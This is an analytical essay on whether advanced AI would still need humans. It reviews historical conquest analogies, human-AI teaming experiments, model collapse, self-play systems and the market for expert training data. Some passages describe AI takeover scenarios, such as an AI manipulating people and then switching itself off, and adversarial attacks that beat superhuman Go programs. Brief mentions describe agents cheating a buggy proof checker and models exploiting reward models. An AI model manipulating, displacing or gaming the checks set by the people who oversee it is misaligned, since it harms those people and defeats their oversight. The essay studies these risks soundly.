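Smallpox killed both the defenders and Cortés's allies, and readers of Kokotajlo's essay objected that it explains the conquest better than diplomacy does. He replied that Cortés had got a long way before the epidemic, and that disease played no part in Afonso's success. However, Afonso had a more limited aim than Cortés, since he wanted only ports.

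The Spaniards' allies lost power more slowly and less evenly than Kokotajlo suggests when he writes that the Spaniards later betrayed them and broke their treaties. When Tenochtitlán surrendered, there were about a thousand Spaniards in Mexico, and Tlaxcala and Texcoco were in the best position to dominate the region. Restall counts another 26 years of war in and around the former empire, and colonial rule took decades to form. According to Mexico News Daily, Tlaxcala kept some autonomy and a separate identity in exchange for accepting the Spanish king and Catholicism. Its soldiers continued to fight for Spain, as far away as the Philippines.

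But the Tlaxcalans had to keep asking for what they had won. Around 1552, a generation after they could have decided whether Cortés lived, their council ordered an epic painting of the alliance, the *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*. *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule* interprets the painting as an attempt to influence the king.

The Spaniards also continued to need local people to farm, build and fight, whereas an AI system with enough robots would not. But people could inspect an AI system's internals, test it in many simulated alliances, and retrain it when it failed, none of which the Tlaxcalans could do with Cortés.

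### Domestic animals and willing servants

The biophysicist Gregory Stock (2026), in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, thinks a superintelligence would not need to remove people, because they already serve it. He imagines a middling AI that wants more power stations, chips and rare earth minerals, and decides to convince people that acquiring these things is their own idea. Stock observes that people are already acquiring them, and that many of the cleverest neglect their families to do it. He also doubts that AI would compete with people for the Earth's surface, since machines do better in the cold vacuum of space than on a wet planet.

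Stock then describes how an AI could get rid of people if it wanted to. It would wait a hundred years while people put it in charge of transport, commerce and factories, and trained robots to do everything they do. Then it would switch itself off, and the world would go dark. Stock doesn't expect this to happen, but his scenario undermines his own reassurance. The AI depends on people at first, but their last important job is to build the robots that replace them, and by the end they can't live without the AI.

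Domestic animals show that usefulness can protect a species without giving it freedom. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in 1627, while more than a billion cattle are alive today. Cattle are this numerous because they are useful to people, but farmers decide which of them breed and when they die. Farmers also prefer calm animals, so Anderson's scenario, in which people are asked to have less aggressive children, looks much like domestication.

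At present, though, human developers decide which models to train further, copy or delete, and they select for helpfulness much as farmers breed livestock for calmness.

### What the precedents can support

In most of these cases, usefulness delayed or prevented displacement but seldom preserved autonomy. Tlaxcala came closest to keeping its autonomy because it had an army the Spaniards needed and a council that could bargain on everyone's behalf, whereas horses could not collectively refuse to work. The Neanderthals do not fit the pattern, since nothing indicates that modern humans ever depended on them.

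People also design and train AI, whereas the weaker party in these cases did not design the stronger one. They can try to give AI a lasting concern for human beings, and they can test it before they depend on it. But even if training produces the goals that developers intend, this helps only if someone can choose the overall outcome. Farmers replaced horses with tractors because each found it profitable, and none of them decided to end the use of horses. Companies competing to automate work could similarly displace people without anyone having wanted that result.

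The sample is very small, and writers chose the cases because they already seemed to fit. History is long enough that someone looking for a stronger party that discarded a weaker one would find an example whether this happened in 80% of such encounters or 20%, so finding one is little evidence for either rate. Kokotajlo did a little better, because he made a prediction before searching. He knew of Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that he would find a third such conqueror from the same period, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes. But he was searching for successes. When asked later about failures, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar.

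The lesson depends on which precedent is chosen. Flowering plants and their insect pollinators, for example, have depended on each other for more than 100 million years without either absorbing the other.

A single case can refute a claim that something never happens. The history of horses shows that a long record of new jobs doesn't guarantee that more will always follow, and Cortés's conquest shows that a conqueror doesn't have to start out stronger than everyone he defeats. But a few hand-picked cases can't show how likely either outcome is with AI.

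## Experiments on humans and AI systems working together

Experiments can measure how much people add to a particular AI system on a particular task, which historical precedents cannot show. Researchers give the same problems to people, to an AI and to teams of both, then compare the scores. If the AI scores S alone and the team scores T, people have added T − S, which the first section compared with the cost of keeping them.

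### Beating the better partner

Many studies test only whether AI helps people. Researchers call it augmentation when people working with AI score higher (T) than people working alone (H). Human-AI synergy is harder to achieve because T must also exceed the AI system's score on its own (S). Suppose a radiologist finds 80% of tumors alone and 86% with the help of an AI system that finds 90% by itself. This is augmentation but not synergy, because the hospital would find more tumors by using the AI alone.

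A superintelligence would be the stronger partner at nearly every cognitive task, so the experiments most relevant to the dispute are those in which the AI already outperforms people. In those experiments, synergy means that T is greater than S.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers extracted 370 effects and put them on a common scale, Hedges' g, which is roughly

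g = (team's average score − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation.

On average, human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average team would do better than about 74% of people on their own. But teams scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better partner alone, so using only that partner would have given better results on average.

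The results depended on the task. About 85% of the effects came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and teams did worse than the better partner by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, teams beat the better partner by 0.19. Only 34 effects came from creation tasks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the gain could be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task is better established. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea, which a person may supply, with a lot of routine detail that AI fills in well.

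Which partner was stronger mattered even more. Teams beat both partners working alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments shows how this can happen. The researchers changed only the task, keeping the interface, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy the same.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Team |
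|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people's mistakes about the hotel reviews were unrelated to the AI's, the two would disagree about 48% of the reviews, and the AI would be right in about 69% of those disagreements. Someone who can't tell when the AI is wrong would therefore do best by always deferring to it. The participants did not always defer, which lowered the team's accuracy by four percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, which would explain the success with birds.

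### Newer systems

Most of the AI in those experiments could not generate text or images, and all of it predates July 2023. The same three researchers expected generative AI to be more promising, because people use it for creation tasks. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. AI agents searched for the studies, read them and extracted the numbers. The version of October 26, 2026 covers 420 papers.

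| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Team against people alone (95% interval) | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better partner (95% interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Effects in the comparison with the better partner | 370 | 171 |

The intervals overlap, so the figures do not show that teamwork has got worse, but generative AI has not produced synergy on average. When the researchers left out eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to 0.20. People gained much more from AI's help when the AI was the stronger partner.

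Only 171 of the 1,955 effects in the new analysis come from experiments that also tested AI alone, and those experiments may be unrepresentative. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed studies, and because peer review is slow, it will tend to miss the newest models.

The AI agents may have misread some papers too. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from another company do the same. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions based on abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in its sample. These checks were small, and models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

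### Who makes the final decision

A person may have had something to offer even if the team scored below its AI member. Someone with no useful knowledge could match the AI by accepting every answer it gave, so a lower team score means that the person overruled the AI in the wrong cases. A better interface or procedure might have prevented this and brought out knowledge that the AI lacked. The experiments measure the T that a particular procedure achieved, which may be well below the T that the same partners could have achieved.

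In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, people made the final decision after hearing from the AI. Those experiments therefore mostly measure how teams perform when a person, often the weaker partner, is in charge. An AI system in charge of the same team could treat each human opinion as evidence and ignore it in cases where it usually misleads. If the AI judged those cases well, T would not fall below S.

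So the losses are weak evidence that people would be useless to a superintelligence, but they are more worrying for human power. If a bank or hospital gets better results when nobody can overrule the machine, it has a reason to take the final decision away from its staff, even if they have information the machine lacks. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that keeping people involved may help catch rare but very harmful errors. A test of average accuracy can miss that benefit.

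Dividing the work might help more than asking people to approve or reject the AI's answers. Only three of the 106 older experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. Their teams beat the better partner by 0.22, but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is too wide to support a conclusion. In the newer analysis, teams with some division of labor also did better compared with the better partner (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues present the benefit of dividing the work as an idea to test, because they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways.

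### Doctors and language models

Researchers can avoid bad teamwork by keeping people and AI systems apart and combining their answers afterwards. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,133 written descriptions of patients from an online platform for medical professionals. The study had 40,762 responses from physicians, each containing one diagnosis or a ranked list. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

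A diagnosis in place r on a list received w/r points, where w was a weight based on the accuracy of the list's source. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. Suppose a model has a weight of 1 and a doctor 0.8. The model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, so pneumonia gets 1 point and the clot 0.5. If the doctor lists only the clot, its total rises to 1.3 and it moves into first place. A doctor with less weight than the model can therefore still change the answer, most easily when the model already has the right diagnosis further down its list.

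Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the five models combined outperformed 85% of physicians. Even so, adding a single physician's answers improved the accuracy of every model. Groups of physicians and models also outperformed groups of only physicians or only models. The study therefore found synergy even though the human partner was usually weaker, whereas such combinations did badly in the meta-analysis.

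Combining doctors and models worked because they made different errors. The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54% of cases, depending on the model. An individual physician listed it in 30 to 38% of those cases, most often in first place. So in at least about a tenth of all cases, a physician listed the right diagnosis when the model did not. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom put the same wrong diagnosis first, and did so less often than two models did. The physicians therefore added a kind of variety that more models did not, and the estimator formula requires such variety from a weaker partner.

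Five physicians together did even better, listing the correct diagnosis in 55 to 65% of the cases that a model had missed. The models listed the correct diagnosis in only 17 to 32% of the cases that five physicians had missed. But each additional physician helped less than the one before, so a diagnostic system would need several doctors for each case, but not a large number.

These models are now more than two years old, and the best of them gained least from a physician's help. If that pattern continues, current models will gain less. Zöller and colleagues also consider the gains they measured an upper bound on what clinics could expect, because the platform's editors may have chosen cases for their educational value and left out many ordinary ones. A clinic would also have to persuade doctors to give an opinion before they saw the AI's.

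Live collaboration in medicine has had less consistent results. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of clinicians who used language models. In studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using AI did not always outperform it. Medical documentation improved, but about 26 to 36% of it still contained factual errors.

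### Forecasting

Forecasting is a useful test because neither people nor machines can look up the answers. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people six questions about future events and let them consult a chatbot. One group's chatbot had instructions to follow the methods of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Another's had instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. A control group had a weaker model that made no numerical predictions.

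Both of the stronger chatbots made people's forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate than the control group's. Oddly, the one that gave deliberately bad advice helped almost as much as the one that gave good advice. One question with extreme answers strongly influenced this result. Without it, the good chatbot improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. The researchers had also worried that everyone would copy the chatbot and make the group as a whole less accurate, but the data did not consistently show this. The trial mainly compares groups of people, so it measures how much AI helps people (augmentation) and cannot show what people added to the AI.

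*Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 and Claude 2 made forecasts and then revised them after seeing the median human forecast. This made the models 17 to 28% more accurate, so people had something to add. But a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. Here the AI made the final forecast, and it also made poor use of the human one.

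People were then well ahead of AI at forecasting. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, reported that its professional forecasters still led and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. AI may be ahead of that schedule. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in July suggested that AI now matched superforecasters on a regularly updated set of questions. On September 5, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

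These results do not establish that AI is now the better forecaster. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from the newsletter Telling the Future, compares the tournaments to exhibition matches and notes that "parity" here means a difference too small to detect statistically. The newsletter's author works with Preseen, which makes AI forecasters, so he has no obvious reason to play down their success.

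AI may also still be worse than top superforecasters at conditional forecasts, such as how a particular election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The experts cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought so, although they were waiting for a proper test. Decision-makers need this kind of forecast most, because it estimates what might follow from each choice.

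A person can improve an AI's forecasts even if the two are equally accurate. Researchers often score a probability by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. Under this scoring, the diversity prediction theorem implies that if a person and an AI are equally accurate overall, their average is more accurate than either of them as long as they sometimes disagree. With a typical disagreement of 20 percentage points, averaging lowers the score by 0.01, compared with a score of 0.25 for answering 50% every time. But in that case, if the person's score is more than 0.02 worse than the AI's, a simple average is less accurate than the AI alone, and the person's forecast should get less weight.

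Two current practices reduce what people can add in this way. Telling the Future reports that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. This probably makes their errors more like the AI's. The best AI forecasters also combine models from several companies. These models research different parts of a question and debate the answer, which provides some of the variety that people used to supply.

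### From short tasks to chess

All these experiments use short tasks with answers that researchers can score, so they leave out much of what partners might do for each other over months or years. Hemmatian and colleagues use a definition of hybrid intelligence that requires people and AI to keep improving by learning from each other, and a session of an hour or two cannot test that. The 2024 meta-analysis also had to exclude tasks that people or AI could not do alone, because it required separate scores for people and AI. Some of the most valuable joint work might be of this kind, perhaps including recent proofs in mathematics.

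The experiments also use systems with abilities fairly close to people's, while the dispute is about systems far more capable than people. Chess has a longer record of machines that overtook people and kept improving.

Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he introduced "advanced chess", in which both players can consult a chess program during the game. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he drew a six-game advanced chess match 3–3 with Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. In a 2010 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, Kasparov wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are too few to prove much, but the result fits the common finding that AI narrows the gap between stronger and weaker people.

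In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and computers. The entrants included Hydra, one of the strongest chess computers of the time, and several grandmasters using chess engines. The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two American amateurs who used three computers. They had ratings of roughly 1,700 and 1,400, while a grandmaster usually has at least 2,500. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong computer and, more surprisingly, strong players who had a machine but a worse way of working.

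This is the best-known example of human-AI synergy, and it supports the suspicion that many experiments fail because of poor procedures. But it was a single tournament. The grandmasters knew far more about chess but did not win. The amateurs' main skill was running engines, comparing their suggestions and deciding which positions to examine more closely, and a program could do some of that too.

Chess engines have since become so strong that a grandmaster who overrules one during an ordinary game will nearly always make its play worse. The best engines are rated above 3,500 on computer rating lists, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales are not strictly comparable, but the engines are clearly stronger.

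People may still have something to add in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. A player can choose openings that lead to complicated positions, run an engine for many hours on a line it had dismissed, and compare several engines. Players can also recognize a fortress, a position in which one side is well behind but the other cannot break through. Engines have sometimes wrongly reported a large advantage in such positions.

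This help now rarely decides a game. In recent world championship finals, about nine games in ten have been draws. At that rate, even a player who won every game that was not a draw would score only 55%. Under the standard rating formula, a rating advantage of D points gives an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

so 55% corresponds to an advantage of about 35 points. The difference between the best engines and the best people is more than 600.

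The draws do not directly measure what a person adds, because both players use engines and no engine plays alone. Draws might also be common because there is a limit to how well chess can be played. Most experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, and once an engine plays almost perfectly, no partner, human or machine, can improve its results much.

People could therefore still improve a chess engine's play for at least eight years after a computer beat the world champion, but they can now add very little. The timetable may be different in other fields. People have more room to contribute in medicine and forecasting than in chess, because performance in those fields is still far from the best possible, and because a doctor may notice something about a patient that nobody has told the model, whereas both chess players can see the whole board. But AI systems in these fields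 are improving quickly. In forecasting, they went from trailing the best humans to rivalling them in about a year.

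## Experiments on AI training without human data

Chess engines, medical models and forecasting systems all had their skills before anyone asked people to work alongside them. But people had already contributed to most of these systems by writing the text developers trained them on. People keep some bargaining power if AI continues to need new text of this kind, but if it needed the text only at the start, a misaligned system would lose no training data it needs by doing without people.

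Developers can replace human text with text generated by earlier models, or they can let a system try things and learn from the results. Learning from results has worked much better, at least where a computer can check whether a result is good.

### How models lose rare cases

Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, explain it with an idealized model that learns perfectly from whatever it sees. Each generation trains on M samples from the one before. Something that the old model produces with probability q is missing from all M samples with probability

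(1 − q)^M.

With 1,000 samples, a fact that appears once per 1,000 samples on average has about a 37% chance of vanishing in the first round. If it vanishes, the next model gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return. A fact that appears once per 100 samples has only about a 0.004% chance of vanishing in that round, but its share drifts at random from one generation to the next and will probably reach zero eventually. Rare cases therefore disappear first, and others follow until a single outcome remains. Real models also learn imperfectly, which adds errors.

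The researchers then trained OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles, and trained each later generation on text generated by the previous one. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, but by the fifth generation the model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. Later generations produced more of the sentences to which the original model assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. Performance fell when the team kept none of the original articles, but fell only slightly when it mixed a random 10% of them into each round.

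### Keeping the original data

Developers usually keep old data when they collect more, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared adding to the training data in each generation with replacing it. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous set, errors grew with every generation. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, errors stayed level or fell. Adding data worked less well for a model that generated pictures of faces. Errors still rose, though much more slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

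The same researchers proved how errors build up in a simple statistical model. Suppose the first round of training produces an error of 1. If synthetic data replace the old data, each round adds another 1. If the data accumulate, round i adds at most 1/i², because the newest data make up a shrinking share of all the data, and the total error never exceeds about 1.64. If each round instead replaces all the data with a larger synthetic set, round i adds roughly 1/i, and the total error grows slowly but without limit.

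| Generations | Replace the data | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Add to the original data (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

A fixed archive is enough to prevent collapse in this model, so AI would need what people have already written but nothing new from them. The archive may not even have to be written by people. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" children's stories, so that experiment shows the value of keeping a good starting set, whoever wrote it. However, an AI trained on an old archive would become outdated even if it never collapsed, because the archive wouldn't cover later events.

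Later studies disagree about how serious the problem is. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, conclude that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, that larger models are more prone to it, and that recovery is nearly impossible. But *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) found that modest shares of synthetic data worked and that larger models could probably tolerate more. It tested models of up to 12 billion parameters on mixtures with up to half synthetic data.

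Part of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions in the research, some of which conflict. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model avoids collapse if its errors stay below some limit over the generations. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) says a model has collapsed if its errors are much larger than those of a model trained on the same amount of natural data. A series of models that settles at a mediocre level could count as collapsed under the second definition but not the first.

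The largest of these experiments suggests that the kind of synthetic text matters. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models. With a lot of training data, models trained on one third web pages rewritten by AI and two thirds ordinary web pages reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rewritten pages was no faster than training only on ordinary ones. Models trained only on textbooks that an AI wrote from keywords did notably worse, and mixtures containing these textbooks showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. A rewritten page still contains what its human author knew, which may explain why it is safer. These models trained on synthetic data only once, so the experiment can't show what would happen over many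 generations.

Checking synthetic data before training on it can also help. In an experiment in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), a simple statistical model got steadily worse when it was repeatedly trained on unfiltered synthetic data, but it stayed stable when a good checker filtered the data. However, each round also pulled the model towards the information already built into the checker. AI can learn far more from its own output if the checker is reliable on questions nobody has answered yet, as the rules of a board game are.

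### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. It had first learned to predict the moves in thousands of human games and then improved by playing itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started with random moves and learned entirely through self-play, in which a system learns from games against itself or from problems it sets itself.

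Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how this works. A neural network looks at a position and gives a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. A search then simulates 1,600 continuations and arrives at better move probabilities, π. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, z, which is 1 or −1. Training adjusts the network to reduce

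(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty that keeps its parameters from growing too large. The first part teaches the network to predict the winner, and the second teaches it to prefer the moves that the search preferred. A better network makes the next search stronger, so the program always has a slightly better teacher than itself.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and Hassabis (2017) write in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The score exaggerates the benefit of leaving out human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and a different search. A fairer comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which had the same basic algorithm and network design but also learned from human games and used hand-made features. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained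 for 40 days, beat Master by 89 games to 11.

A network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero that learned only from human expert games was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. The network trained on human games remained better at predicting professionals' moves.

People still supplied the rules, the hardware and the learning method, but only once. A million more human games or a better human player would have been of little use to the finished program.

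### Beating a superhuman program

KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, also learned through self-play and plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat it. This opponent was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

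The opponent is so bad at Go that even amateurs beat it. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't predict a loss until one move before the capture.

People can use the same method. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Tseng, 2023) describes how the amateur player Kellin Pelrine defeated KataGo in 2022. Pelrine, a member of the research team, had learned the method from records of the adversarial program's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

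The weakness has been hard to remove. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses:

- KataGo's developers had added examples of the trick to its training. The program then never lost to the original attacker, but with further training the attacker won 92% of games again, using a slight variation.
- The researchers put a program through nine rounds in which it learned to resist an attacker and the attacker then learned to beat it. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, still won 81% of games when the program used a moderate amount of search.
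- They built a program on a different type of neural network, and it lost to the same kind of attack.

Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only faces opponents with the same strength and style may never explore the positions that both misjudge. If so, self-play can produce a system that beats the best people but lacks an idea that a novice could learn in a few minutes.

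This gap does not mean that the program needs people. Nobody has shown that human games would have closed it, and a machine found the winning method, although a person could then learn it. A more varied group of AI opponents might be enough to close the gap, just as a second AI with different errors could replace the human adviser in the estimation example.

The result is more encouraging for people who worry about takeover, because it shows that a system can be far better than people on average and still lose to them. But the attacker could examine KataGo's response to any position and practise against a fixed copy over a huge number of games. A hostile superintelligence would be unlikely to allow this. Its developers would have this kind of access before they released it, so they have good reason to look for such weaknesses early.

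### Problems with checkable answers

Self-play needs a way to score results, and mathematics and programming can provide one. A computer can compare a numerical answer with the correct one, test whether a program runs properly, or check each step of a formal proof. Developers use these checks in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results instead of showing it examples to imitate.

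Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, the average score is 0.25. Training then makes the steps in each correct attempt more likely, in proportion to 0.75 (1 − 0.25), and the steps in each wrong attempt less likely, in proportion to 0.25. The model learns nothing from a problem that it always or never solves, because every attempt then scores the same as the average.

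The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without giving it worked solutions written by people. The model's accuracy on a difficult American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. People still chose the problems and supplied the correct answers.

*Absolute Zero* (Andrew Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also removed the need for problems supplied by people. One model both sets programming puzzles and solves them. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples, and a computer checks the answer by running the code. If the model solves a puzzle a fraction s of the time, its reward for setting that puzzle is 1 − s, or zero if it never solves it, so the reward is highest for puzzles that are hard but possible. On tests of programming and mathematics,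 the best of the resulting models did slightly better on average than comparable ones trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected.

"Zero" describes only the last stage of training. The model had already learned to read and program from a huge amount of human text and code. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, but a language model that started with random words would almost never solve a problem by accident, so it would have nothing to learn from.

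David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that human data will make up a smaller share of what AI learns from. They write that developers have used up most of the best human data, or soon will, and that imitation cannot take AI beyond what people already know. They expect future agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions over months or years. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated about 100 million more. The system might not have got started without the human proofs.

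Outside mathematics, Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from measurements such as a person's heart rate, a student's exam results or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. This would extend the method to many more fields, but learning from the world is slow. AlphaGo Zero played millions of games in three days, while an agent comparing ways of teaching might have to wait a school year for each set of exam results.

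### What a program cannot score

A checker can also have errors, and a capable system will find them. In the simulated mathematics conference that Genewein and colleagues describe, agents learned to cheat because of a bug in the proof checker. Measurements of human life leave much more room for this. An agent rewarded for exam results might teach students little beyond how to pass exams, and somebody would have to notice that this isn't what the school wanted.

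No program can reliably score whether a joke is funny, whether a doctor broke bad news kindly or whether a will divides an estate fairly. Developers therefore often ask people which of two answers they prefer, and train a second model to predict their choices. A common formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B)),

where R is the score that the second model gives each answer. If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The main model then learns to produce answers with high scores. If it moves too far from the answers that people compared, it may start to exploit the second model's mistakes, so developers need to collect new comparisons.

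AI can also take over much of this work. In 2022 Anthropic described a method in which people supply written principles and a model uses them to compare answers, so people don't have to make each judgement. Experts can also write detailed marking schemes that a model applies. For HealthBench, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians helped write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

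An AI's target can therefore still depend on human judgement even if very few people do the judging. Questions of taste and ethics do not guarantee everyone a role, even if no machine can work out from first principles what people want. A few hundred physicians can write the criteria for a system that treats millions of patients, just as the earlier example needed only 10,000 technicians to keep the power stations running. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could ask a person whether a cake tasted good, but only an agent trying to please people would need the answer.

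### What developers pay for

AI companies still spend heavily on human knowledge. In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which organizes people to label and write training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. In October 2025 Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train AI, reached a valuation of $10 billion. Mercor said it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, which comes to about $550 million a year.

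These sums are good evidence that models lacked something experts had, since the companies could have used cheap synthetic data instead, but they are weak evidence that the need will last. Much of the work is writing problems, model answers and marking schemes that developers can reuse, so a developer may have to buy each expert's knowledge only once. Spending could be highest shortly before it collapses, as with wages just before machines take over the last human task. It will last longer in fields where answers soon go out of date.

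The payments also go to people whose knowledge is scarce. Most human writing in training data came from people who shared it online for other reasons, and AI is weakening some of those reasons.

### Fewer reasons to share knowledge

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions, and its archive has been valuable training data. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs, 2024) compared activity there with activity on Russian and Chinese counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little help. Within six months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites.

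The fall does not seem to have been limited to trivial questions, whose loss might have been harmless. The average quality of posts, measured by users' votes, did not rise, and experienced users also posted less. The decline has since gone much further. Users asked fewer than 5,000 questions in December 2025, down from roughly 200,000 a month at the peak in 2014. ChatGPT did not cause all of the decline, since activity was already falling before its release.

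Many programmers now put their questions to a chatbot, and the company that runs it may keep the conversations. Shumailov and colleagues expected records of genuine human interaction with AI to become more valuable as machine-written text filled the web. An AI developer with hundreds of millions of users may therefore lose little when a public forum declines. The decline hurts people who want to read the answers for themselves and smaller developers that have no such records.

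Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar (2026) model how this could go wrong in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own situation. A farmer who studies a failing crop mainly wants to save it, but her neighbors also learn a little from what she finds. If AI tells her what to do, she has less reason to investigate. She may make a better decision this year, but the community's general knowledge grows more slowly.

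Suppose 10% of general knowledge goes out of date each year and people add 10 units a year. The stock of knowledge settles at 100 units. If AI advice reduces their contribution to 2 units, the stock eventually falls to 20. In the economists' model, a loss of knowledge can cause further loss, because people who know less gain less from investigating a problem. General knowledge eventually disappears in the model if AI advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their efforts in response.

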